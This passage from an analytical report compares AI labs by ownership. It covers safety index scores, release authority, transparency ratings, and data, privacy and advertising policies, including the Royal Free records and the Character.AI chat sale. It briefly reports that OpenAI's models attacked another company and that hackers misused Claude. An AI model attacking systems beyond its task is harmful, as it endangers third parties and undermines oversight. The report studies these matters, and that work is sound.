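On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they propose limits on how far AI may surpass people but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft also asked for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. None of the embedded labs is known to have delayed its own training for safety reasons.

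Ownership fits this decision better than the other three, but not in the direction that theories about rich parent companies predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs without parents, waited even though they had the most to lose from waiting. If two of the six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX) were going to slow down, and ownership had no bearing on which, the chance that they would be the two without parents is one in 15. That would be suggestive if the two groups differed only in ownership.

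The labs also differed in how dangerous their models were. OpenAI slowed down after its models had attacked another company, which would have alarmed almost any owner. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models in 2026, so they encountered the new dangers first. A selection effect could also explain the difference, because the founders of both labs started them partly out of concern about AI risk, while Meta's and Microsoft's labs grew out of existing businesses.

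The companies' written promises were almost useless for predicting what they would do. Anthropic and OpenAI had both weakened their pledges to pause, and in the first half of 2026 each would support a general pause only if its rivals agreed to the same terms. Both then slowed down without any such agreement. OpenAI's framework seems to have helped, because it had defined a critical level for hacking before Astra came close to it, and the company cited that level in explaining the pause. But Google's and Meta's frameworks also have danger thresholds, and neither company is known to have held back a training run because of one.

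A company's position in the race, rather than its ownership, could explain the difference. The leaders can lose six weeks and still be near the front, but Google had fallen behind and missed several deadlines, so it would have lost its chance to catch up. In the experiment on AI races, people who were behind were also more inclined to make unsafe choices. Google briefly led the field in November 2025 and is not known to have slowed down then, but neither is any other lab, and the break-in at Hugging Face came eight months later.

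## What safety ratings show when companies are grouped by owner

Safety ratings cover more of what labs do than comparisons of individual decisions, and they put Chinese and European labs on the same scale as American ones. The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report a danger. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

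Seven outside experts graded the companies from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

### The scores by type of owner

The table compares the results with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing lab with no parent company.

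| Company | Parent company in June 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | None | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | None | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
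| DeepSeek | None, unless the hedge fund High-Flyer counts | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | None | No score | 0.33 | – |

The averages for Summer 2026 are:

- With a parent: (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87 + 0.65) / 4 = 1.21, with a range from 0.65 to 2.01.
- Without a parent: (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.47 + 0.33) / 5 = 1.32, with a range from 0.33 to 2.66.

The labs without a parent company took the top two places and the bottom two, so you can tell very little about a lab's score from whether it has a parent. The two groups' averages differ by only 0.11. Of the 126 ways to split the nine companies into groups of four and five, 110 would give a difference at least that large.

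The cloud-tied labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have an average safety rating of 2.47, while the others, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.56. This gap is weak evidence that depending on a cloud company makes a lab safer, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also American, rich and ahead in AI development, and their founders worried about AI risk from the start.

The result also depends on a few doubtful choices. If High-Flyer counts as DeepSeek's parent, companies with a parent average 1.06 and those without average 1.54, a difference of 0.47. Even then, 53 of the 126 possible groupings would produce a difference at least as large. The institute probably included Mistral because it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Without Mistral, the companies with no parent would average 1.57.

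### Within the United States and China

Ownership seems to matter more among the American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both score higher than the three companies with a parent, Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32) and xAI (0.65). The first two average 2.47 and the other three average 1.33. If ownership had no bearing on the scores, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in ten.

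But this split was only a few months old. In December 2025 xAI had not yet joined SpaceX, and its score of 1.17 was far below Google DeepMind's 2.08. The split became perfect when xAI changed groups, which would have happened even if SpaceX had changed nothing at the lab.

In China, Alibaba scored 0.87, while Z.ai and DeepSeek average (0.88 + 0.47) / 2 = 0.68, so the company with a parent did better. If DeepSeek were also counted as having a parent, the companies with one would average 0.67 and Z.ai, alone in the other group, would be ahead with 0.88. The comparison is weak evidence because moving one company reverses it. Z.ai and Alibaba, whose ownership is clearer, differ by 0.01.

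A company's country predicts its score much better than its type of owner does. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, although xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Part of the gap may arise because American labs show that they are careful by publishing voluntary promises, while Chinese labs mostly do so by following government rules and standards. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law to make the grading fairer. But it found no binding national rule in China explicitly covering frontier AI risks, and all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment.

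### xAI's fall and Meta's rise

SpaceX bought xAI between the two editions, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. At first sight, the fall looks like evidence that the purchase made the lab less safe. Meta rose from sixth to fourth without a change of owner.

The main reason for doubt is DeepSeek, whose score fell slightly more than xAI's although nobody bought the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek 0.37, and its score then rose to 1.02 before falling to 0.47. DeepSeek had the same backer throughout, so a change of owner can't explain either the rise or the later drop of about half a point.

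The spread of sexualised images made by Grok can directly explain only a small part of the fall in xAI's score. xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter edition, which came out before the scandal. An F covers scores below 0.7, and each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a worse score for harms could have lowered xAI's total by at most 0.12 of the 0.52 it lost. The scandal may also have influenced the experts' opinion of xAI in other domains.

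Most of the fall came from governance, where xAI went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D. The purchase may have mattered here in two ways. First, xAI answered the institute's questionnaire in 2025 but not the one sent in April 2026, eleven weeks after the sale. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares at the time, and its lawyers may have preferred to say nothing. Second, xAI used to publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that guide how a chatbot behaves, and had promised to keep them up to date, but the institute listed the last update as December 2025.

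One of the governance grade's four indicators is whether a company's legal structure and ownership let it put safety before profit, and the only new fact the institute listed for xAI under that indicator was the sale to SpaceX. If the experts lowered the grade because of the sale, the lower grade isn't evidence of the sale's effects. This matters less for the group averages. Counting F as zero, governance grades average about 0.9 for companies with a parent and 1.0 for those without.

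Between editions, two of the eight experts from winter also left, one new expert joined, and the institute added indicators for military use and major incidents.

Meta's rise in rank exaggerates its improvement. In the winter edition, only 0.19 separated fourth place from eighth, so a gain of 0.22 was enough to pass several companies. (OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is even less meaningful, because its score dropped by 0.03.) Meta did publish a more detailed safety framework in April 2026 and let outside evaluators test its Muse Spark model before release. The experts also noticed a change in attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. This suggests that managers can change a lab's safety practices while the owner and its advertising business stay the same.

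Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, even though the new framework dropped the company's promise to stop work on a critically dangerous model. The experts apparently gave more weight to the added detail than to the lost promise. Someone who cares mainly about whether a lab would stop such work could reasonably have lowered the grade.

### Who can stop a release

Ownership may have a more direct effect on who can stop a release that executives want. The Future of Life Institute criticised Google DeepMind for leaving this unclear and OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule their safety advisers. The table gives the rules in each company's framework.

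| Lab | Who decides | Who else could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with an officer responsible for the safety framework | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that rivals already pose more risk; otherwise their power is unclear |
| OpenAI | The company's leaders | A safety committee of the board can reverse the decision |
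| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The framework names no board committee |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases |
| xAI | The framework doesn't say | The framework names nobody |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs without a parent, are the only ones whose rules give directors a definite power over some releases. Ownership may well explain this. An embedded lab usually has no board of its own, and its parent's directors also have to oversee a search engine or a social network. Alphabet could still set up a committee with power over Gemini releases, so a lab inside a larger company can have this kind of check. Google's Launch Review forum might already provide one, if it can refuse a release that senior executives want.

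The difference may be smaller in practice. OpenAI's board had the formal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it couldn't make the decision last. No public record shows OpenAI's safety committee reversing a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive normally has the final word.

### Other ratings and counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, tests and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had made some indicators harder to satisfy. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last, averaging 15.

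By this measure, the frontier labs with a parent did slightly better. All four were in the middle group, while neither of the two labs at the bottom had a parent at the time. Google and Amazon also scored higher than OpenAI, which contradicts the neat split among American labs in the Safety Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same results, xAI tied for the lowest score with 14 out of 100. The results came out two months before SpaceX bought xAI, so the purchase didn't cause xAI's secrecy, though it may have affected it later.

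How a company earns money seemed to matter more than who owns it. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM scored 95. This fits the idea that business customers demand documents before signing a contract. But none of the three competes at the frontier. Amazon was the only frontier company that Wan and colleagues also classed as selling mainly to businesses, and it was in the middle group. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

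Neither labs with a parent company nor those without one have a consistently better record on safety commitments. Seven of the nine companies in the Safety Index signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three signatories with a parent have published one, though xAI did so before it had a parent. Z.ai and Mistral, which have no parent, have not. The labs without a parent look better on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all signed it. Google also signed, but xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

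The institute also counted research papers from 2023 to May 2026 that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI. It extended a list compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
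| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind published more of this research than OpenAI, and in 2023 it published more than OpenAI and Anthropic together. A rich parent can evidently pay for a lot of safety research. The numbers fell slightly each year after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, but this is weak evidence that product work was crowding out research, because seven papers in five months is a rate of about 17 a year, which would be the lab's highest in the period. Companies with a parent average 13 papers each and those without average 15, so the count distinguishes the two groups no better than the scores do. Counting papers also gives minor and important ones equal weight and leaves out unpublished work.

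### What the grades measure

Most of these grades measure what companies disclose. If a lab tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing, the experts can't distinguish it from a lab that does no testing. The Future of Life Institute says it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume official reports are true. It also can't judge how well a lab protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

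The current harms domain depends less on disclosure, since the experts could look at safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Grades in this domain don't follow ownership either. Anthropic came first with a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and only xAI and Mistral got an F.

The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the first five places, though Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba. One reason is that careful companies have more to report. But answering also raises a score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers fill gaps in the public record.

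Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google described one in its answers to the institute's questionnaire and scored 5.6 out of 10 for quality, just below Anthropic's 5.7 and above OpenAI's 5.4. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so Google would have scored much lower if it had ignored the questionnaire, even though its employees would have had the same protection.

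Not submitting a report lowers a company's transparency score less if the company has already published a lot. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports for the transparency index in 2024 but not in 2025, when Wan and colleagues had to collect the information themselves. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's fell by 37.

A large parent company can also lower a lab's grade for reasons unrelated to the lab. The evidence on how Google DeepMind treats whistleblowers includes a claim by a Google sales employee in Britain, which a judge dismissed, and a lawsuit by a former director of Google's cloud business. Alphabet is so large that it will have more such disputes than a lab with a few thousand employees, even if it treats people equally well. The institute found no reported cases at Mistral or DeepSeek, but that may only be because they are smaller or attract less attention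 from reporters.

Companies can gain credit on some indicators for agreeing with the institute's own politics. These indicators cover support for AI regulation and endorsement of a 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. Even if both positions are wise, holding them may not show how carefully a company tests its models.

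### Why nine companies are too few

The small difference between the group averages doesn't show that ownership has no effect. If the nine companies were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a parent would run from about 1.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Each end of that range is roughly as large as the gap between Anthropic and Meta, so the scores are compatible with a large effect in either direction, or with none.

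The nine companies also aren't a random sample, because the institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models. It left out Microsoft and Amazon, which would both have been in the group with a parent company. The same few experts graded all the companies, so an expert who distrusts advertising businesses could lower several scores at once. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the experts disagreed. Future editions will mostly grade the same companies, so they will add evidence about ownership only when another lab changes hands.

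## What data policies let each kind of lab do

California law requires any sizeable company with customers in the state to publish what kinds of personal data it collects, where it gets them and why it uses them. Labs can keep their safety tests private, so comparing their privacy policies depends less on their willingness to disclose than comparing their safety ratings does. However, a privacy policy only covers what a company may do with people's data. The company might never do some of the things its policy allows, or it might break its own rules.

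### Six chatbot developers in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which accounted for six of them. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to rules about the company's chatbot, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents they had missed. They sorted the contents by hand into categories taken mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

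Researchers who reviewed six companies' policies concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless those customers agree. How a lab treats chats therefore depends more on whether they come from a consumer or a business customer than on who owns the lab.

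Ownership didn't predict how long the companies kept chats either. Two of the four companies with an embedded lab, Amazon and Meta, kept at least some chats indefinitely, as did OpenAI, one of the two labs without a parent. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic normally deleted them after a time. All six appeared to keep some data for longer, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

The rules on children varied just as much within each group. Anthropic accepted nobody under 18, though it didn't verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but didn't train on their chats, and Google trained on them only if the teenager agreed. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, because their policies made no exception for them.

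Ownership clearly mattered only for data from a company's other products. Google, Meta and Microsoft all reserved the right to train on such data. Microsoft listed Bing, MSN and people's interactions with its ads, while Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. OpenAI had few other products to draw on, and the study recorded it as not using such data. Companies with more data weren't always less careful with it, though. Microsoft was the only one of the six to say that it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them.

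The study has limits besides its small sample. Companies often write that they "may" use data in some way, and King and colleagues generally took this to mean that they do, which could overstate actual use. The companies' documents are also confusing enough to cause specialists to make mistakes. The study's abstract counts four companies that train on data from other products, while its table of data sources lists three.

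### Seven companies' policies compared

The table extends the comparison to SpaceXAI and Apple and uses newer documents where possible, mainly Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The rows for Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Apple are based on what those companies said in 2024 and 2025, and their rules may have changed since.

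| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | How long it keeps chats | Data from other products | Uses chats for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, but users can switch this off | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed them | Gemini exchanges data with Gmail, Photos and other apps | No |
| Meta | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | No fixed limit | Trains on posts and photos; combines data from linked accounts | Yes |
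| Microsoft | Yes, but users can opt out | 18 months by default | Trains on data from Bing, MSN and ads | Yes, it matches ads to the conversation |
| SpaceXAI | Yes, but users can opt out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Trains on public posts from X | Musk announced plans for this in 2025 |
| Apple | No | Its AI servers keep nothing after answering | Siri can use information stored on the phone | No |
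| OpenAI | Yes, but users can opt out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Few other products; receives some data from advertisers | Yes, on the free and cheapest plans |
| Anthropic | Users choose, but in 2025 the switch started in the "on" position | Up to five years if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days | Few other products | No |

Default settings matter because most people never change them, but what users lose by changing them matters too. Google's users can turn off a setting called "Keep activity", which takes future chats out of training and shortens storage to 72 hours. But they then can't use Gemini with Gmail and Google's other office apps, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave on the setting that also permits training. Only a company that runs an email service can tie email features to a training setting in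 this way.

### Why Anthropic began training on chats

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. That August it announced that everyone on its consumer plans would have to decide by 8 October whether to allow training. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it would keep users' chats for five years instead of 30 days if they agreed. The change didn't apply to business customers.

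Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues count it as training by default. Both descriptions are defensible. After the deadline, existing users had to answer a pop-up before they could continue, but the pop-up's switch was already set to allow training.

Every lab wants more training data, which is a likelier reason for the change than a parent company or advertising. Those can't explain it, because Anthropic had neither, and *Updates to our Privacy Policy* still described Claude as free of ads in July 2026. King and colleagues note that developers have already collected most of the English text on the public web, and that more websites now block the programs that gather it. Chats are also unusually useful because they record what people ask a model to do and where it fails.

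Anthropic may even have wanted the chats more because it had no other products to supply data. But the other large American developers were already training on chats, so Anthropic may have decided to stop accepting a disadvantage, as it later did with its pause pledge. It also gave a safety reason, saying the chats would help it detect scams and abuse more accurately.

### Posts, car cameras and phones

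X's users discovered in July 2024 that a setting, on by default, let xAI train its models on their public posts and chats with Grok. Ireland's data regulator took X to court in August, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, two weeks after xAI bought X.

The posts were therefore going to xAI at least eight months before the two companies merged. Musk's control of both was enough to allow this. To predict where a lab gets its data, it helps to know who controls the companies around it as well as who formally owns it.

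Tesla's cars film the road and their surroundings, and Tesla trains its driving software on clips from customers who agree to share them. A chatbot company couldn't easily collect similar data. Tesla told customers the recordings were anonymous, but in 2023 Reuters reported that some employees had shared customers' videos on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a car. Several former employees said the software they used at work could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the car's owner lived. Customers who read Tesla's policy carefully wouldn't have learned any of this, and people walking past the cars had never agreed to be filmed.

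Apple has gone furthest in limiting its own access to users' data. It runs simpler AI tasks on the phone, so the request never reaches the company. Harder tasks go to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024 and designed to delete a person's data as soon as it has answered. Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software, so its promise is easier to check than most. King and colleagues cite Apple as a developer that doesn't train on its users' data. When Apple agreed in 2026 to build its new models on Google's Gemini, the two companies said that Apple's AI would keep running on Apple's devices and servers.

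Selling phones makes this policy easier, because Apple gets paid whether or not it learns anything from a request. But that can't fully explain the policy, because Apple was already selling phones in 2019, when contractors were listening to Siri recordings, including some of medical conversations. Apple started asking users for permission only after The Guardian reported the practice. It later agreed to pay $95m to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing. The current policy may also have contributed to Apple's assistant lagging behind its competitors, since a company that sees fewer conversations has less to learn from.

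### Advertising based on conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. For example, someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using the AI each month. Meta said it wouldn't show ads based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects. It also said it would combine WhatsApp chats with activity on a user's other accounts only if the user had linked the accounts. People could adjust their ad preferences, but they could keep their AI chats from being used this way entirely only by not using the AI.

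Fortune (2025) reported that the change also applies to what people say to Meta's AI through its smart glasses. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* compares versions of the policy and notes that Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user. A person who avoids the chatbot could still end up in its records if a friend asks it for advice about them.

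Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, defended the announcement by saying that many people had assumed the company was already using their conversations. She may well be right, but those people hadn't necessarily agreed to it.

OpenAI started using chats for advertising less than two months later, although it had no social network or search engine to support. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had added Britain, Japan and several other countries by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company chooses ads based on the current conversation and, unless the user turns this off, past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. People on the free plan can turn off ads, but then they get fewer messages and lose access to some features.

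OpenAI also set limits on advertising. It doesn't share anyone's chats with advertisers, show ads to users it believes are under 18, or place ads near conversations about health or politics. It also denies that ads affect ChatGPT's answers, but a privacy policy can't show whether that's true.

In the blog post *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), the security researcher Buchodi traced an identifier that OpenAI creates on ChatGPT and ties to the user's account. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put a piece of OpenAI's code on their own websites. When the user visits one of those sites, the code sends OpenAI the identifier and details of what they are looking at. Buchodi observed the code on more than a thousand sites. Retailers have installed similar code from Meta and Google for years.

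This is good evidence that OpenAI can link a person's browsing to their chats, but not that it does. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company saw the final match, which would happen on OpenAI's servers. The data Buchodi captured included a record that the user had consented to analytics, so someone who refuses analytics cookies may avoid this tracking.

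In October the news site 404 Media bought ads on ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. It found that an advertiser can upload email addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at the people on the list who use ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that it usually deletes the uploaded files within a day.

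OpenAI's help page says that it chooses ads using information that "stays within ChatGPT". That seems inconsistent with advertisers uploading customer lists. OpenAI's privacy policy is more accurate because it allows the company to receive information from advertisers, such as what a person has bought. But PPC Land, a site about the advertising business, noted that the policy doesn't identify OpenAI's marketing partners or explain how the data reaches the company.

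The contrast with Google is the best evidence here that ownership matters less than how a product earns money. Google gets most of its revenue from advertising, yet in October 2026 it said it wasn't using Gemini chats to show ads and would clearly announce any change. It can wait because it already sells ads beside the AI answers in its search engine. OpenAI has no older business like this, so without ads its paying customers and investors would have to cover the cost of its free users.

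A lab can start using chats for advertising much more quickly if its parent company has other products. Meta already had the advertisers, the tracking code and a record of what each person liked, so it only needed to add the conversations. OpenAI started with the conversations and has been building the rest.

### Patient records from the Royal Free hospital

When a lab changes hands or its owner reorganises it, people's data may go with it. The best-known example is DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In September 2015 the trust agreed to supply about 1.6 million partial patient records for Streams, an app to warn doctors and nurses about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records identified patients treated in the previous five years. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the trust signed the agreement with Google UK Limited rather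 than DeepMind.

In 2016, New Scientist obtained the agreement and revealed how much data it covered. The magazine reported that the records included details of HIV infections, abortions and drug overdoses. DeepMind promised never to link the records to Google accounts, products or services, and appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work.

Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. Its statement, reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), said that patients hadn't been adequately informed about how their records would be used. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2017), the trust had shared the records so that DeepMind could test whether the app was safe. A patient with a broken arm expects doctors to see their records, but probably doesn't expect a technology company to use those records to test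 software. The regulator also criticised the trust for sending records that still identified patients.

The regulator could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but chose not to. ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) records the outcome as an undertaking, a signed promise to make changes. The trust had to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and pay for an independent audit. SecurityWeek reported that DeepMind did not have to do anything, because the law made the trust responsible for the data. In Shavell's terms, DeepMind had little legal reason to take more care, since any penalty would have fallen on the trust.

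In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new health division at Google, and it closed the panel of outside reviewers. Critics saw this as a betrayal of the earlier promise. DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled the records and that nothing would move without their consent. The transfer went ahead in September 2019, after most of the hospitals using DeepMind's services had signed new contracts with Google. In 2021 Google decided to shut the app down.

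Nobody has shown that Google connected the records to its advertising or to people's accounts, so DeepMind may have kept its promise in the narrowest sense. But many people took the promise to mean that Google would stay away from the records. DeepMind could not guarantee that, because Google could move the team at any time. The promise failed in much the same way as the safety conditions DeepMind's founders obtained when they sold the lab.

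Google's ownership explains the later transfer better than it explains the original breach. In 2015 DeepMind was fairly independent, and it wanted to build something useful for nurses and doctors. A hospital and a start-up with no parent company could have made the same mistake.

### Character.AI's chats in a bankruptcy sale

The bankruptcy of Character.AI is a good reason for people who distrust large technology companies to hesitate before confiding in a small, independent one. Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and its users talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that the company stores every exchange. In 2024 Google hired the founders and paid for a licence to the technology, but it didn't buy the company.

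After that deal, parents began suing the company in October 2024 over harm to children who had used its chatbots. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations but kept their old chats. Giella mentions the restriction among several safety measures in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and put its business up for sale.

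State attorneys general intervened two days later. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that they asked the court to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any data sale. Their notice put the service's monthly users at more than 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). At that stage they were only reserving the right to object.

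In November they did object, and by then the group included the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia. They said that Character.AI had promised never to sell its users' data. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the auction would include the chats of 2.1 million minors. Some of the chats were sexually explicit conversations with children, according to *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026). Constantin also reported that the only bidder the company had named was formed one day before the company selected it. A buyer that new has little record of handling private data for a court to examine.

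The objection seems to have had some effect. Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32m, or about $1.60 for each monthly user. The company said adults' data would go to the buyer, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. The sale still needed the court's approval.

Under American bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company that promised never to sell personal data can still sell it if a judge approves the sale after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. The judge has to consider the interests of creditors as well as users, and a chatbot company's user conversations may be among its most valuable remaining assets.

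Other labs' users face a similar risk. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer personal data "along with other assets" to a successor in a bankruptcy or sale. OpenAI has also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers, but that promise would not prevent an advertiser from buying the whole company.

A rich parent company makes bankruptcy much less likely, so Gemini's chats are unlikely ever to be sold at auction. But data given to an embedded lab may move to another part of the company, as the Royal Free's patient data did, usually without a judge or attorneys general examining the transfer. The best protection against both risks is choosing a company that deletes conversations quickly, whoever owns it.

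### Persuasion and the detection of misuse

Years of chats can reveal a person's fears, health, finances and relationships in detail. King and colleagues warn that developers could use such records to profile people. A company, or someone who stole the records, could use them to work out which argument would persuade a particular person to buy a product, change their vote or reveal a password. Storing chats is therefore a safety issue as well as a privacy one, especially as models become more persuasive.

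Experiments have produced different results on how much personal information helps a model persuade people. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates, excluding ties. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people, found that tailoring arguments to the person increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade had a much larger effect. Neither experiment gave a model years of someone's private conversations, so the effect of the data that labs hold remains uncertain.

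An owner's other products could make such persuasion more effective. Meta could in principle combine what people tell its chatbot with what they look at on Instagram, then choose what the chatbot says and which posts they see afterwards. Anthropic could use only what people had told Claude or connected to it. No evidence has emerged that Meta runs anything like this for political persuasion, and its rules exclude political conversations from ad targeting, though it could change those rules.

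Stored conversations also help labs catch people who misuse their models. Someone planning a cyberattack may ask a series of questions that look harmless one at a time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. A lab that deleted every conversation immediately would find such misuse much harder to detect. Apple's approach protects privacy better, but it would be poorly suited to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

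The labs keep some of this protection without training on everyone's chats. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, whether or not the user has allowed training. Google reviews some chats for safety even when people have turned "Keep activity" off, although it normally stores them for only 72 hours, which may be too short to notice a plan that develops over several weeks. OpenAI also monitors what people write for misuse. A lab can do all this monitoring without using the same conversations to choose ads.

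## Experiments on whether commercial aims change chatbot behaviour

Experiments can test whether a company's commercial aims change its chatbot's answers, which privacy policies don't show. Researchers can ask chatbots from several companies the same questions, or give a chatbot a sponsor and see whether its advice gets worse. But most published tests measure how a model behaves when given a commercial aim, and only a few examine products as companies sell them.

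### Manipulative patterns by company

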